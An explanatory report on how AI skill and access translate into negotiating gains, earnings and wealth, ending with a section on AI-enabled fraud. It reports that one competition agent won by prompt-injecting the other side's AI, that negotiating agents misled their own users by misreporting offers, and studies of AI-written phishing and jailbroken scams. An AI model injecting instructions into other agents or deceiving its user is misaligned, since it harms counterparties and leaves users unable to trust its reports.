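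The model's capability mattered more for how much value the two agents created together and for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. With the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in such a contract, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A user can avoid some of these losses by having ordinary software check the profit before the agent signs.

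### What good instructions do

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of user-written instructions, a competition run on a single model, GPT-4o-mini. In the early analysis, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents, which negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. Participants practised on cases such as the sale of a lamp. In the final round, their agents had to buy or sell a chair and negotiate a tenancy and a job offer.

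Before the final round, the researchers used the preliminary results to simulate repeated competitions. When each agent took part in 100 to 200 negotiations, the same agent usually won at least 95% of the time. So some instructions were consistently better than others on the same problem, but this doesn't show that the person who wrote them would have won with a new prompt or a newer model.

Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals but won less per deal. Those whose instructions emphasised dominance won more per deal. An instruction to be aggressive can therefore raise the price but make a sale less likely, which may be another reason why aggression had little overall effect in Project Deal.

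According to MIT Sloan, the overall winner had its agent work through goals, trade-offs and the other side's priorities before making offers. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the other agent in an ordinary message. Here the user's skill is in manipulating someone else's AI, and better security could remove the advantage.

A simple instruction can also move a lot of money. Liang and Xu told agents how much each side would lose from delay. These patience settings explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. A user in a hurry can therefore gain by telling the agent to bargain as if delay mattered little.

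A model of bargaining that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 shows why. Two sides take turns making offers, and *δ* is how much a dollar received one round later is worth to them now. The side that makes the first offer receives this share of the surplus:

*share* = (1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂)

Here *δ*₁ is the first side's patience and *δ*₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.90, the first side gets about 53%, or $2,105 of $4,000. If its agent bargains with a *δ*₁ of 0.95 and the other side believes it, its share rises to 69%, or $2,759. But if the other side also moves to 0.95, the first side's share falls to 51%.

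Such a trick is unlikely to give anyone a lasting advantage, because it takes one sentence and the other side can copy it. If many people use it, their agents may take longer to reach deals without changing the average split. The agents in this experiment already lost 21% to 34% of the available surplus to delay, depending on their patience settings.

Comparing the 90% share with the 63% from the car experiment can't show whether patience matters more than wording, because each share depends on how much that factor varied in the study compared with everything else. If Imas, Lee and Misra had recruited only expert negotiators, instructions would probably have explained less of the variation, even though a badly written prompt would have worsened their deals just as much.

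### Whether stronger models need less help

Some evidence suggests that better models reduce the value of human guidance in negotiation. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students at realistic bargaining. Extra software that guided the agents' reasoning helped weaker models much more than the leading ones. In the invented table above, skilled instructions also add less to the stronger model.

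*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps for users to stay involved after the agent starts. Across seven games and eight models, an agent with an active user won 13.7% more on average than one that worked alone from a written description of the user's preferences. The gain was 7.0% when the user talked with the agent at the start and then gave only passive replies, and there was no gain when the user was passive throughout. The gain from an active user was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 1.7% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, which could have been due to chance.

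The user in these tests was another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the gains came from useful guidance but didn't require a skilled human. If an AI can supply this guidance, people who can't write it themselves may be able to buy it.

When users were involved, agents misled or pressured the other side about twice as often. In 14.3% of games, they also misled or pressured their own user, for example by misreporting an offer. Users might not notice this behaviour. It was unrelated to how much the agents won, so a higher payout is no evidence that an agent has been honest with its user.

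Bargaining can also increase the total gains available to everyone. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each valuing the colours differently. People earned most when they could hand their turns to an AI agent, although they preferred an AI that only gave advice. About half the gain from these agents went to people who hadn't used them, because the agents proposed trades that were good for others too. The researchers had written the agents' instructions, so users needed no skill at prompting.

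When judging whether an advantage in negotiation concentrates power, it matters whether one side gains at the other's expense. In a job negotiation, an agent may find that the employer cares about the start date and the candidate cares about salary, so both can gain. If researchers measure only the winner's payout, they can't tell whether it came from such a joint gain or from a transfer between the parties.

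### Investing

Investing resembles a contest because, before costs, all investors in a market together earn the market's return, so if some beat it, others must fall behind. Suppose the market returns 7%, and skilled AI users who own a tenth of it earn 9%. Everyone else earns 6.8% on average. The skilled users gain 2 points each year, while the other investors barely notice their loss of about 0.2 points.

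Owning more capital makes the same skill worth more. An edge of 2 percentage points in annual return earns an extra $200 a year on $10,000 and $200,000 on $10 million. The edge may disappear at the larger scale, because large trades move prices against the trader. It may also disappear if many investors use similar models and act on the same information. Unlike haggling over a car, informed trading can also create some value by making prices a better guide to which firms deserve investment.

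*AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality* reports an experiment in which sophisticated investors gained more from AI than less sophisticated ones. AI therefore widened the gap between them, but sophistication in investing is mainly domain expertise. To measure skill with AI, an experiment would have to compare investors who have equal financial knowledge and use the same model, then repeat the comparison with a different model.

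Fund returns are even harder to interpret. A fund that does well after adopting AI may also have better data, faster computers and more experienced staff, all of which its owners can buy. Researchers would learn more about skill by comparing analysts who use the same tools within one firm, or by following the same analysts when their firm changes models. Both methods would need several years of returns, because luck can dominate results over a few months.

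### Disclosure of agent quality

If people can't tell that a weak agent has cost them money, one remedy is to tell them which model represents each side. A buyer could then switch agents, ask for a fixed price or go elsewhere. Stanford HAI reports that a researcher who worked on *The Automated but Risky Game* has called for companies to be open about their use of AI. But disclosure does little for someone who can't afford a better agent, and the buyer's model had only a small effect in that study, which suggests that even upgrading might not help much.

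A model's name is also an unreliable label. Liang and Xu found that the division of the surplus depended on the provider, the role and the opponent, so a leading model could be a poor choice of seller. The name leaves out the instructions, which accounted for most of the variation in the car experiment. Publishing the instructions would be risky, because the other side could use them to find the lowest price a seller would accept.

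Disclosure could even help the stronger side. A seller's agent that is told it faces a weak buyer's agent can hold out for more, or look for such buyers. Researchers could study this by varying what the agents themselves are told. *Diagon* (2026), a test market where AI agents trade work with one another, includes a condition that tells each agent which model family it is dealing with, to test whether agents favour their own family.

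Information about results would probably be more useful than information about models. If a platform showed a buyer what others had recently paid for the same car, the buyer could spot a bad deal without knowing anything about AI. This works less well for one-off goods. It could also lead buyers to accept an average price that is too high.

Changing the rules could do more than disclosure to reduce the advantage of skilled bargainers. Fixed prices leave nothing to negotiate. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, people who know what an item is worth to them can do no better than bid that amount. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends established auction and matching methods for markets of AI agents, because current technical standards let agents identify themselves and pay but don't determine which agent gets a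 resource when several compete for it.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for mediation between agents because users may each choose the design that is best for them given what others do, yet leave everyone worse off, much as instructions to feign patience can prolong bargaining for both sides. But someone has to run the mediator. Imas notes in slides on *Agentic Interactions* that the platform's choices also affect agents' dealings, so the owner of the market could gain some of the power that its most skilled users lose.

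## From better results to income and wealth

A skilled user who produces more with AI doesn't automatically get richer, because other people share in the extra value. Suppose a worker on $80,000 a year doubles their output by directing AI well, and the extra output is also worth $80,000. In this invented example, four parties divide it:

| Who gains | How | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Fees for running the model | $10,000 |
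| Customers | Lower prices or better service | $20,000 |
| Employer | Higher profit | $30,000 |
| Worker | Higher pay | $20,000 |

The worker therefore keeps 25% of the extra value as income, a share called the pass-through. The other shares depend largely on competition. If the employer's rivals use AI just as well, they cut their prices and customers get more of the value. If businesses have only a few AI companies to choose from, those companies can charge more, and Leigh warns that they could become toll roads across the economy.

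### What raises pass-through

Self-employed people have no employer to share the gains with. A freelance translator who charges $1,000 for a job and finishes it in half the usual time keeps the whole benefit, at least until clients realise how quick the work has become and ask for a lower price.

Employers also pay more for a skill that few people have. Over 40 years, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% and their pay rose by 39%, while the number of stock clerks grew by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. These figures come from research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a CNBC story. Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work but the expert parts of stock clerks' work, which let more people become stock clerks. If AI becomes easier to direct, pay for AI skill could fall,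 as stock clerks' pay did.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) describes a similar process. As generative AI spread, it became harder to tell highly skilled workers from others, and competition for their jobs increased. The pay premium for high skill shrank to zero and then turned negative.

Pass-through is also higher when an employer can see who produced a result. A salesperson on commission can point to their sales, but someone who improves one part of a team's report may get no credit for it. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, predict that AI will make it hard for employers to tell whether a strong report reflects ability or effective use of AI, and that employers will rely more on credentials such as degrees. Nobody has tested this prediction, but if it is right, people with great AI skill and no degree could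 struggle to get paid for that skill.

Workers can ask for higher pay if other employers also value their skill. Standard economic theory predicts that workers capture most of the value of skills they can take elsewhere, while employers keep most of the return on their own tools and training. Experience with a public chatbot is easy to take to a new job, but knowing how to run one company's private agents is worth less to other employers, so it gives the worker less bargaining power.

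### Earnings after people adopt AI

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. People who used AI chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor received encouragement. Those who used chatbots without encouragement earned about 4% more.

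Both groups already earned this much more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their pay advantage did not grow afterwards, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out an average effect on pay larger than 2%. Early research on computers also found a pay gap that the tool itself may not have caused. The economist Alan Krueger reported in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned more than similar people who didn't, but John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in 1997 that the same was true of people who used pencils.

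Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots every day, or of people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Someone who does eight hours' work in seven can produce about 14% more. If such people had received even half of that gain as pay, their earnings would have risen by about 7%, which the study would probably have detected.

Fixed pay scales don't explain the result. Most of these workers negotiate their pay every year, and pay changes varied widely between similar people. Software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate individually, did no better than teachers, who are all covered by union agreements, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise.

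Low pass-through is only one possible reason why earnings didn't rise. There may also have been little extra value to share. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that AI saved users an average of 3% of their time, so even full pass-through would have raised average pay by only about 3%. They thought both the modest gain and weak pass-through played a part. Users may also overestimate how much time they save. In the 2024 survey, 85% of users spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks, so employers seem to have received much of the benefit as extra work.

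The study measured whether people used AI rather than how well they used it, and it ended before agents could work alone for days. A few exceptional users could also have gained a lot without changing the average, but they must have been rare, since 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Chatbot users who changed occupation are a partial exception. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because people often change occupation for better pay. But chatbot users moved into new occupations more than non-users did, by the equivalent of about 4 full-time jobs per 100 workers. If AI caused all of these extra moves and each raised earnings by 12%, average earnings would have risen by only about 0.5%, too little for the study to detect. Some people may therefore earn more from their AI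 skill only when they change occupation.

Studies of the United States disagree about what happened to pay in occupations where AI can do much of the work:

- Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in these occupations rose after ChatGPT's launch, while unemployment didn't change.
- Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wages in these occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in others after 2023. They suggest that firms kept the gains from AI. But only 11 of their 321 occupations counted as highly exposed to AI, and the economist Ben Zipperer considers this too few for a convincing conclusion, according to 凤凰网科技.
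- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records and found that firms adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones.

These studies all compare occupations, so they can't show whether people who are more skilled with AI earn more. They might show that accountants did better or worse than plumbers, but not whether an accountant who used AI well earned more than one who didn't.

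### What employers advertise and what they pay

Job advertisements give a much more optimistic picture. In *AI Skills Salary Premium*, by the careers company NextChapter, the median advertised salary was $195,000 in US postings that asked for a specific AI skill and $133,000 in those that never mentioned AI, a gap of 46.7%. The gap fell to 19.8%, or about $32,000, when NextChapter compared postings for the same function, level and industry. Advertised pay can differ from what workers actually earn, and employers that ask for AI skills may pay more for other reasons. Some of these jobs may also involve building AI systems rather than using them.

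Surveys suggest that employers are more likely to say they would pay more for AI skills than to do so. Burleigh (2026), in *Workers feared AI would kill jobs. Instead, it could boost their paychecks*, reports that 72% of employers told the recruitment firm Robert Half they would pay more to recruits with AI skills. But EconoTimes' *Payscale Survey Finds 55% of Organizations Made No AI Pay Changes* reports that 55% of organisations had not adjusted pay for AI skills, although 61% had added such skills to existing roles. If both percentages cover the same organisations, at least 16% added AI skills to existing roles without adjusting pay for them.

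Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) reports that employers are paying much of the premium through bonuses and performance pools. Once the skill becomes common, an employer can stop paying a bonus more easily than it can cut a salary, so a premium paid this way could disappear before it adds much to anyone's wealth.

### From a pay rise to a fortune

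The worker in the first example gets a rise of $20,000 a year for doubling their output, a far larger improvement than most studies have found. Someone who owns $5 million of shares gains $50,000 a year if AI raises their return by one percentage point, without having to be better than other people at anything. At the same extra return, $2 million of shares would match the worker's rise.

The extra percentage point is an assumption, and shareholders may not get it every year. If investors already expect AI to raise profits, share prices will have risen in advance. People who owned the shares before the rise make most of the gain, and later buyers earn an ordinary return.

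If the skilled worker leaves and sells the same work directly to customers, the AI company still gets $10,000 and customers still get $20,000, but the worker also keeps the $30,000 that used to go to the employer. This raises the worker's pass-through from 25% to 62.5% and their extra income to $50,000, the same as the shareholder's.

Next, the founder saves their methods as workflows and hires ten people to use them. Each brings the firm $30,000 of profit a year. If a buyer would pay ten times the annual profit, this part of the business is worth $3 million. An employee who saved half of a $20,000 pay rise every year would need 300 years to save that much, before interest.

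The buyer pays only for profit that will continue after the founder leaves. The founder's own $50,000 adds little to the price if it depends on their personal skill. Skill therefore creates great wealth mainly when the founder turns it into something that works without them, such as software, a brand, customer contracts or trained staff. The founder's wealth then comes from ownership. They also benefit from low pass-through, because they now keep part of the value their employees produce.

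Most founders would do much worse than this. If one in ten such firms reaches a value of $3 million and the rest become worthless, the average value is $300,000. Competitors can also use the same models to copy the service and cut prices, which shifts the gains from the founder to customers. If the founder needs investors to pay for staff and AI, those investors will own part of the firm.

### Why capital could matter more after AGI

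Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do almost any paid work better or more cheaply than people. One argument that ownership matters most is that AGI would make capital more powerful than ever.

At present, investors often can't buy talent because they struggle to judge who is exceptional, can't copy those people, and may not persuade them to take the job. Small teams can therefore beat richer rivals, as the Wright brothers did when they flew before the much better-funded Samuel Langley. With AGI, anyone who could pay for the computing power could run thousands of copies of the best AI worker. An investor could start hundreds of companies run entirely by AI, without finding human founders who were good at directing it.

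If AGI made human labour lose its value, skill with AI tools would lose its value too. People could no longer become rich through exceptional work, and those who already owned assets would keep their lead. Skill would then matter most in the years before AGI, while people could still use it to acquire assets.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. If a few essential steps still require people, the people who can do them could charge a lot. The argument also depends on governments continuing to protect existing property and not redistributing much of it. Even if ownership became fixed, AGI might make goods so cheap that people with few assets could live well, though they would still have little power compared with the largest owners.

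Money has not guaranteed success in AI so far. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI, which had far less money, was first to turn it into a hugely popular chatbot. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because people were still doing the research and AGI would change that.

### How wages could become more equal while wealth becomes less equal

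Ownership could become more important well before AGI. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) modelled AI's effects in the United Kingdom for the International Monetary Fund. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in jobs where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile.

In the model, AI takes over tasks from high earners and reduces their wages, while higher productivity raises the wages of low earners. But firms also need more capital, and its supply can't expand freely, so its return rises. High earners own the most capital, particularly shares in businesses, so their wealth grows even as their wages fall.

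Rockall and colleagues measure the result with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 100 (one person has everything).

| Technology | Change in wage Gini | Change in wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.73 points | +7.18 points |
| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.05 points | +6.89 points |

In another version of the model, AI also makes workers in exposed jobs more productive. High earners' wages then fall less and low earners' wages rise less. Wage inequality may barely shrink, but wealth inequality still rises markedly.

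The model assumes that AI will take over tasks on a similar scale to earlier automation, which could be a large underestimate. It also leaves out differences in AI skill, and its data exclude entrepreneurs and self-employed people, who are the most likely to turn such skill into ownership. So it shows how wages can become more equal while wealth becomes more concentrated, but it can't show whether skilled founders would be among the new rich.

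Wealth in the United States is already very unequal. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes that the top tenth of households own 59% of wealth and the bottom half less than 3%. If all assets rose in value by the same percentage, the top tenth would get 59% of the gain.

Workers' share of US business output outside farming also fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to 凤凰网科技. Some researchers think decades of automation helped cause this decline, so it isn't clear how much AI has contributed.

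### The inequality paradox

Chen and Meng argue that AI could increase inequality precisely because it makes workers' performance more equal. They call this the "inequality paradox". Their basic model can be simplified to:

*output* = *ability* + *AI's contribution*

Suppose one worker produces 10 units and another produces 20. If AI adds 30 units to each worker's output, they produce 40 and 50. The gap is still 10 units, but the stronger worker now produces 1.25 times as much as the weaker one, rather than twice as much.

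According to Chen and Meng, value then shifts from ability to assets that competitors can't easily copy, such as private data, computing hardware and distribution networks. Far fewer people own these than have useful skills, so total inequality can rise.

Whether AI narrows income gaps depends partly on who can get the best systems. If AI is a cheap commodity, the equalising effect may be stronger. If the largest benefits come from private systems, the firms that own them gain an advantage over other firms. Inequality also depends on how much of their profit these firms share with employees. Generous sharing at a few leading firms can widen the gap between workers, because their staff will earn much more than people who do the same work elsewhere.

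Chen and Meng's model can't predict whether total inequality will rise or fall, and they describe their contribution as "the mechanism not a verdict on the sign". The model also leaves out AI skill, because it assumes that a novice and an expert who prompt the same AI receive equally good drafts. If AI adds 60 for a worker with an ability of 10, who directs it well, and 30 for a worker with an ability of 20, they produce 70 and 50. The weaker worker is then ahead, but the two are no more equal than before. The paradox is most convincing if AI becomes so easy to direct that everyone gets much the same out of it.

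### Cheap expertise and easier ways to start a firm

AI can also give people expertise they couldn't otherwise afford. Suppose the owner of a small café can't pay a lawyer $3,000 to check a lease, but AI can check it for a few dollars and help the owner avoid a $5,000 mistake. No lawyer loses income, because the owner wouldn't have hired one. Figures on pay for AI skill don't include this kind of benefit.

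Barr adds that AI could help people with a good idea start a business even if they lack skills such as finance, accounting or programming. But it also makes starting a business easier for their competitors. Wealth would spread if many small firms each found their own customers, but not if one firm could serve the whole market and the superstar effect dominated. Cheap advice also doesn't guarantee higher profits. The AI adviser had a near-zero average effect on Kenyan businesses.

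Research by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle offers some support for the optimistic view. RF Berlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* reports their finding that poorer groups gain more on average from generative AI than richer groups, unlike with earlier technologies. This could be true even if the IMF model is right, because incomes can become more equal while asset values rise.

But people have to use AI to benefit from its expertise, and use is unequal. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no education beyond high school. In *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, Manning (2024) expected high earners to benefit most at first because they already do much of their work on computers.

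### What it costs to use agents at scale

A skilled user with a $20 subscription can't direct hundreds of agents all day. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000, or seven and a half times the $80,000 salary in the earlier example. The median had been just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Mink in the newsletter *The Rundown AI*. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reported in September that some researchers were using far more.

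OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs may be well below list prices. High spending also doesn't prove that the researchers use AI well. But if there is enough good work for the agents to do, a larger budget makes skill with them more valuable, much as more capital makes an investor's skill more valuable. A skilled person without money needs an employer or investor to pay for the agents, and has to give up part of the profit.

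Falling prices could reduce this dependence. OpenAI announced in *Building abundant intelligence* that it had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. If the whole $2,400 bill fell by 80%, a year's use would cost $120,000, still more than most people could pay. After the cuts, Terra costs ten times as much per token as Luna. Cheaper tokens also let rich users run more agents, so the gap between rich and poor users may not narrow.

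Some models, such as Anthropic's Mythos models, aren't available to most people at any price, and AI companies can use their own models before anyone else. Mink notes that early access gives these companies time to develop ways of working with a new model, and large budgets let them apply those methods at scale. An equally skilled outsider therefore starts later and with fewer agents.

### Remedies for unequal skill and unequal ownership

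Different policies act on different parts of the path from skill to wealth:

| Policy | What it acts on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training in AI use | Skill | Leaves ownership unchanged |
| Free, tested workflows and checklists | Skill | They go out of date as models change |
| Subsidised access to agents | Access | Skilled users may gain most from it |
| Stronger competition between AI companies | Access and the profits of owners | Other firms may keep the savings |
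| Profit-sharing and shares for employees | Pass-through and ownership | Helps only people who work at successful firms |
| Taxes on capital, with the revenue shared out | Ownership | May slow investment and the adoption of AI |

Manning recommends teaching AI literacy to workers at all income levels. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats AI expertise as one of several skills that education can build. In its model, wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks, so training everyone for the same kind of AI work could backfire. Barr also thinks it would be a mistake to focus on AI skills alone, and expects curiosity, common sense and judgement to matter as much.

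Training makes skill less scarce, which reduces the advantage of people who already have it, but it doesn't reduce the shareholder's extra $50,000. If Chen and Meng are right, successful training could even shift more value to owners, because performance would become more equal and scarce assets would matter more.

Taxes on capital target ownership directly, but they may be expensive. In a version of the IMF model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, a 15% capital tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and the wage Gini by 3.4 points, but it also reduces output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. Rockall and colleagues estimate that these costs are nearly twice what they would have been for earlier automation. The costs depend heavily on how strongly firms respond to the tax, and would be smaller if firms adopted AI almost regardless of it.

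A capital tax would also apply to fortunes that began with AI skill, since those fortunes would come to consist mostly of shares. It could limit how much wealth skilled founders accumulate without the government having to work out whether that wealth came from skill, luck or an early start. But some founders might build less or move elsewhere if they expected to keep less of what they made.

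## AI-enabled fraud and the choice of victims

AI-enabled fraud is the clearest case of people who use AI well taking money from people who can't recognise its use, because fraud creates no extra value for workers, employers and customers to share. The participants in Project Deal also didn't notice when a weaker agent cost them money, but they had agreed to trade.

### When a group is worth targeting

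The economics of choosing victims predate language models. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats each attempted fraud as an investment that may not pay off. In this model, attacking a "viable" person always brings a net gain of *G*, and attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attempt, *C*. If viable people make up a share *d* of a group, attacking everyone in it is profitable when

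*d* × *G* > (1 − *d*) × *C*

which is the same as *d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*). If 1% of a group is viable, a successful fraud must bring in more than 99 times what a failed one costs.

In practice, even susceptible people often don't pay. An adapted version of the condition allows for this by adding a chance of success, *p*:

*v* × *p* × *G* > *C*

Here *v* is the share of people who are viable targets, meaning they might fall for the fraud, *G* is the amount taken from each victim, and *C* is the cost per contact. Suppose the fraud succeeds with 10% of viable targets and takes $2,000 each time, so each viable target is worth $200 on average. At $5 per contact, the fraudster needs 2.5% of the group to be viable to break even. At $0.05, the fraudster needs only 0.025%, or one person in 4,000.

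In a group of a million people, of whom 1,000 are viable, contacting everyone would bring in $200,000. At $5 per contact, this would cost $5 million, so a fraudster would leave the group alone. At $0.05 per contact, it would cost $50,000 and leave a profit of $150,000. The number of victims would rise from zero to 100 without anyone in the group becoming more gullible.

The cost per contact includes the conversation that follows. Herley points out that a first email costs almost nothing, while answering everyone who replies takes a lot of work. An absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria can therefore be profitable, because most people who would have backed out later never reply, and the scammer spends time only on the most credulous. If AI handles the conversation, the fraudster loses very little money when someone gets suspicious after two weeks. Fraudsters can then use more believable stories,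 and potential victims lose a useful warning sign.

### Cheaper conversation and better profiles

Fraudsters can also choose people within a group. Herley assumes that they score each person on what they can observe, such as where the person lives or works, and approach everyone above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off finds more viable people but wastes effort on others. Profit is highest where

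*extra share of viable people reached* / *extra share of others reached* = ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*)

The right-hand side falls as attempts become cheaper, so the best cut-off falls too. Suppose that 1% of people are viable and that the score ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The figures below come from one of Herley's worked curves.

| | Gain is 9 times the cost | Gain is 99 times the cost |
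|---|---|---|
| Viable people approached | 34% | 82% |
| Other people approached | 1.3% | 18% |
| Whole group approached | 1.6% | 19% |
| Whole group defrauded | 0.34% | 0.82% |

If the cost of an attempt relative to the gain falls to one-eleventh of its previous level, the number of victims therefore more than doubles, and fraudsters approach nearly twelve times as many people. The success rate falls, but total losses can still rise.

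Better profiles of potential victims increase the number of victims even if costs stay the same. When the right-hand side of the equation is 100, a fraudster whose score is 90% accurate does best by approaching only 5% of viable people. At 99% accuracy, the fraudster does best by approaching 59% of them. AI may make the score more accurate because it can read the public information about a person far faster than a human can.

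But to learn who is viable, a fraudster needs records of many past victims, which are hardest to get when victims are rare. Herley also stresses that rich people are viable targets only if the fraudster can get their money out. AI reduces the work of talking to victims, but someone still has to move the proceeds through bank accounts or cryptocurrency without losing them.

### Experiments with AI-written scams

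The fall in costs is easiest to see in phishing, which uses messages to trick people into clicking a link or revealing information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided participants into four groups and recorded who clicked a harmless link.

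An ordinary phishing email got 12% of its recipients to click. An email that human experts tailored to the group as a whole got 54%, as did emails that AI researched and wrote for each person. AI emails that a human checked and edited got 56%. With about 25 people per group, the true difference between the experts and the AI could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction, but the gap between the ordinary email and the other three is too large to be chance.

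Clicking a link is also several steps away from sending money. The participants had signed up for emails from a research project, so they may have been more willing to click than most people. However, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity, so some may never have seen the message. Still, the results show that models from 2024, which were much weaker than today's, could write messages roughly as tempting as an expert's.

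The cost difference was far larger than any difference in clicks. Heiding and colleagues researched four people and wrote to them by hand, which took about 34 minutes per person. The automated version cost about four cents per person. If a fraudster's time is worth $15 an hour, each manual email costs $8.50, over 200 times as much. The researchers estimate that AI could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times more profitable, provided the attacker recovers the cost of building the system. These figures cover a single email, so the $0.05 in the earlier example may be too low for a fraud that takes weeks of conversation.

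In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 108 senior volunteers in California each received one to three AI-written emails, and some clicked. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI makes older people easier to deceive.

Long conversations matter more in romance-baiting, where a scammer builds intimacy over weeks of text messages and then pushes a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) concludes that language models may be able to automate these scams completely. In the study's tests, popular safety filters detected 0.0% of romance-baiting dialogues. One likely reason is that these dialogues look like ordinary courtship until someone mentions money. If so, the payment is easier to recognise as suspicious than the messages before it.

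### Reported losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the most detailed official figures. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. About 22,400 of these, with losses of $893 million, mentioned AI.

| Type of crime | Total losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
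|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All reported crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Victims reported losing only about $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, even though voice cloning gets a lot of publicity.

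The true AI share could be much higher than 4.3%, since people can report AI only if they notice or suspect it. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-linked investment losses and more than $8 billion in total investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be just as large if every victim had recognised AI and most scammers hadn't used it. Some complaints may also mention AI when the scammer didn't use it, for example because the fake investment was in an AI company.

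People over 60 reported $7.7 billion in fraud losses, up 59% in a year, but the figures don't show that AI has made them a bigger target. They accounted for 37% of all losses and 39% of losses in complaints that mention AI. Only 1.6% of their complaints mentioned AI, compared with 2.4% of everyone else's. Older victims may be worse at recognising AI, or fraudsters may use it on them less often.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, but doesn't say how much of the fraud involved AI. Adding these losses to the FBI's could count the same case twice. Many victims tell nobody, and the commission has estimated that, with unreported cases included, fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

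The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its total is 7.1 times the FBI's, and multiplying the FBI's $893 million for AI-enabled fraud by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion. The AI estimate therefore adds no new evidence about how common AI is in fraud, and the group seems to have assumed that victims of AI-enabled fraud are as likely to report it as other victims, and to mention AI when they do.

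British figures give some reason to doubt that AI has already caused a sharp rise in fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, puts payment fraud at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4% from 2024. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is slightly less than the £1.31 billion in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The figures are broken down by type of fraud, not by whether AI was involved.

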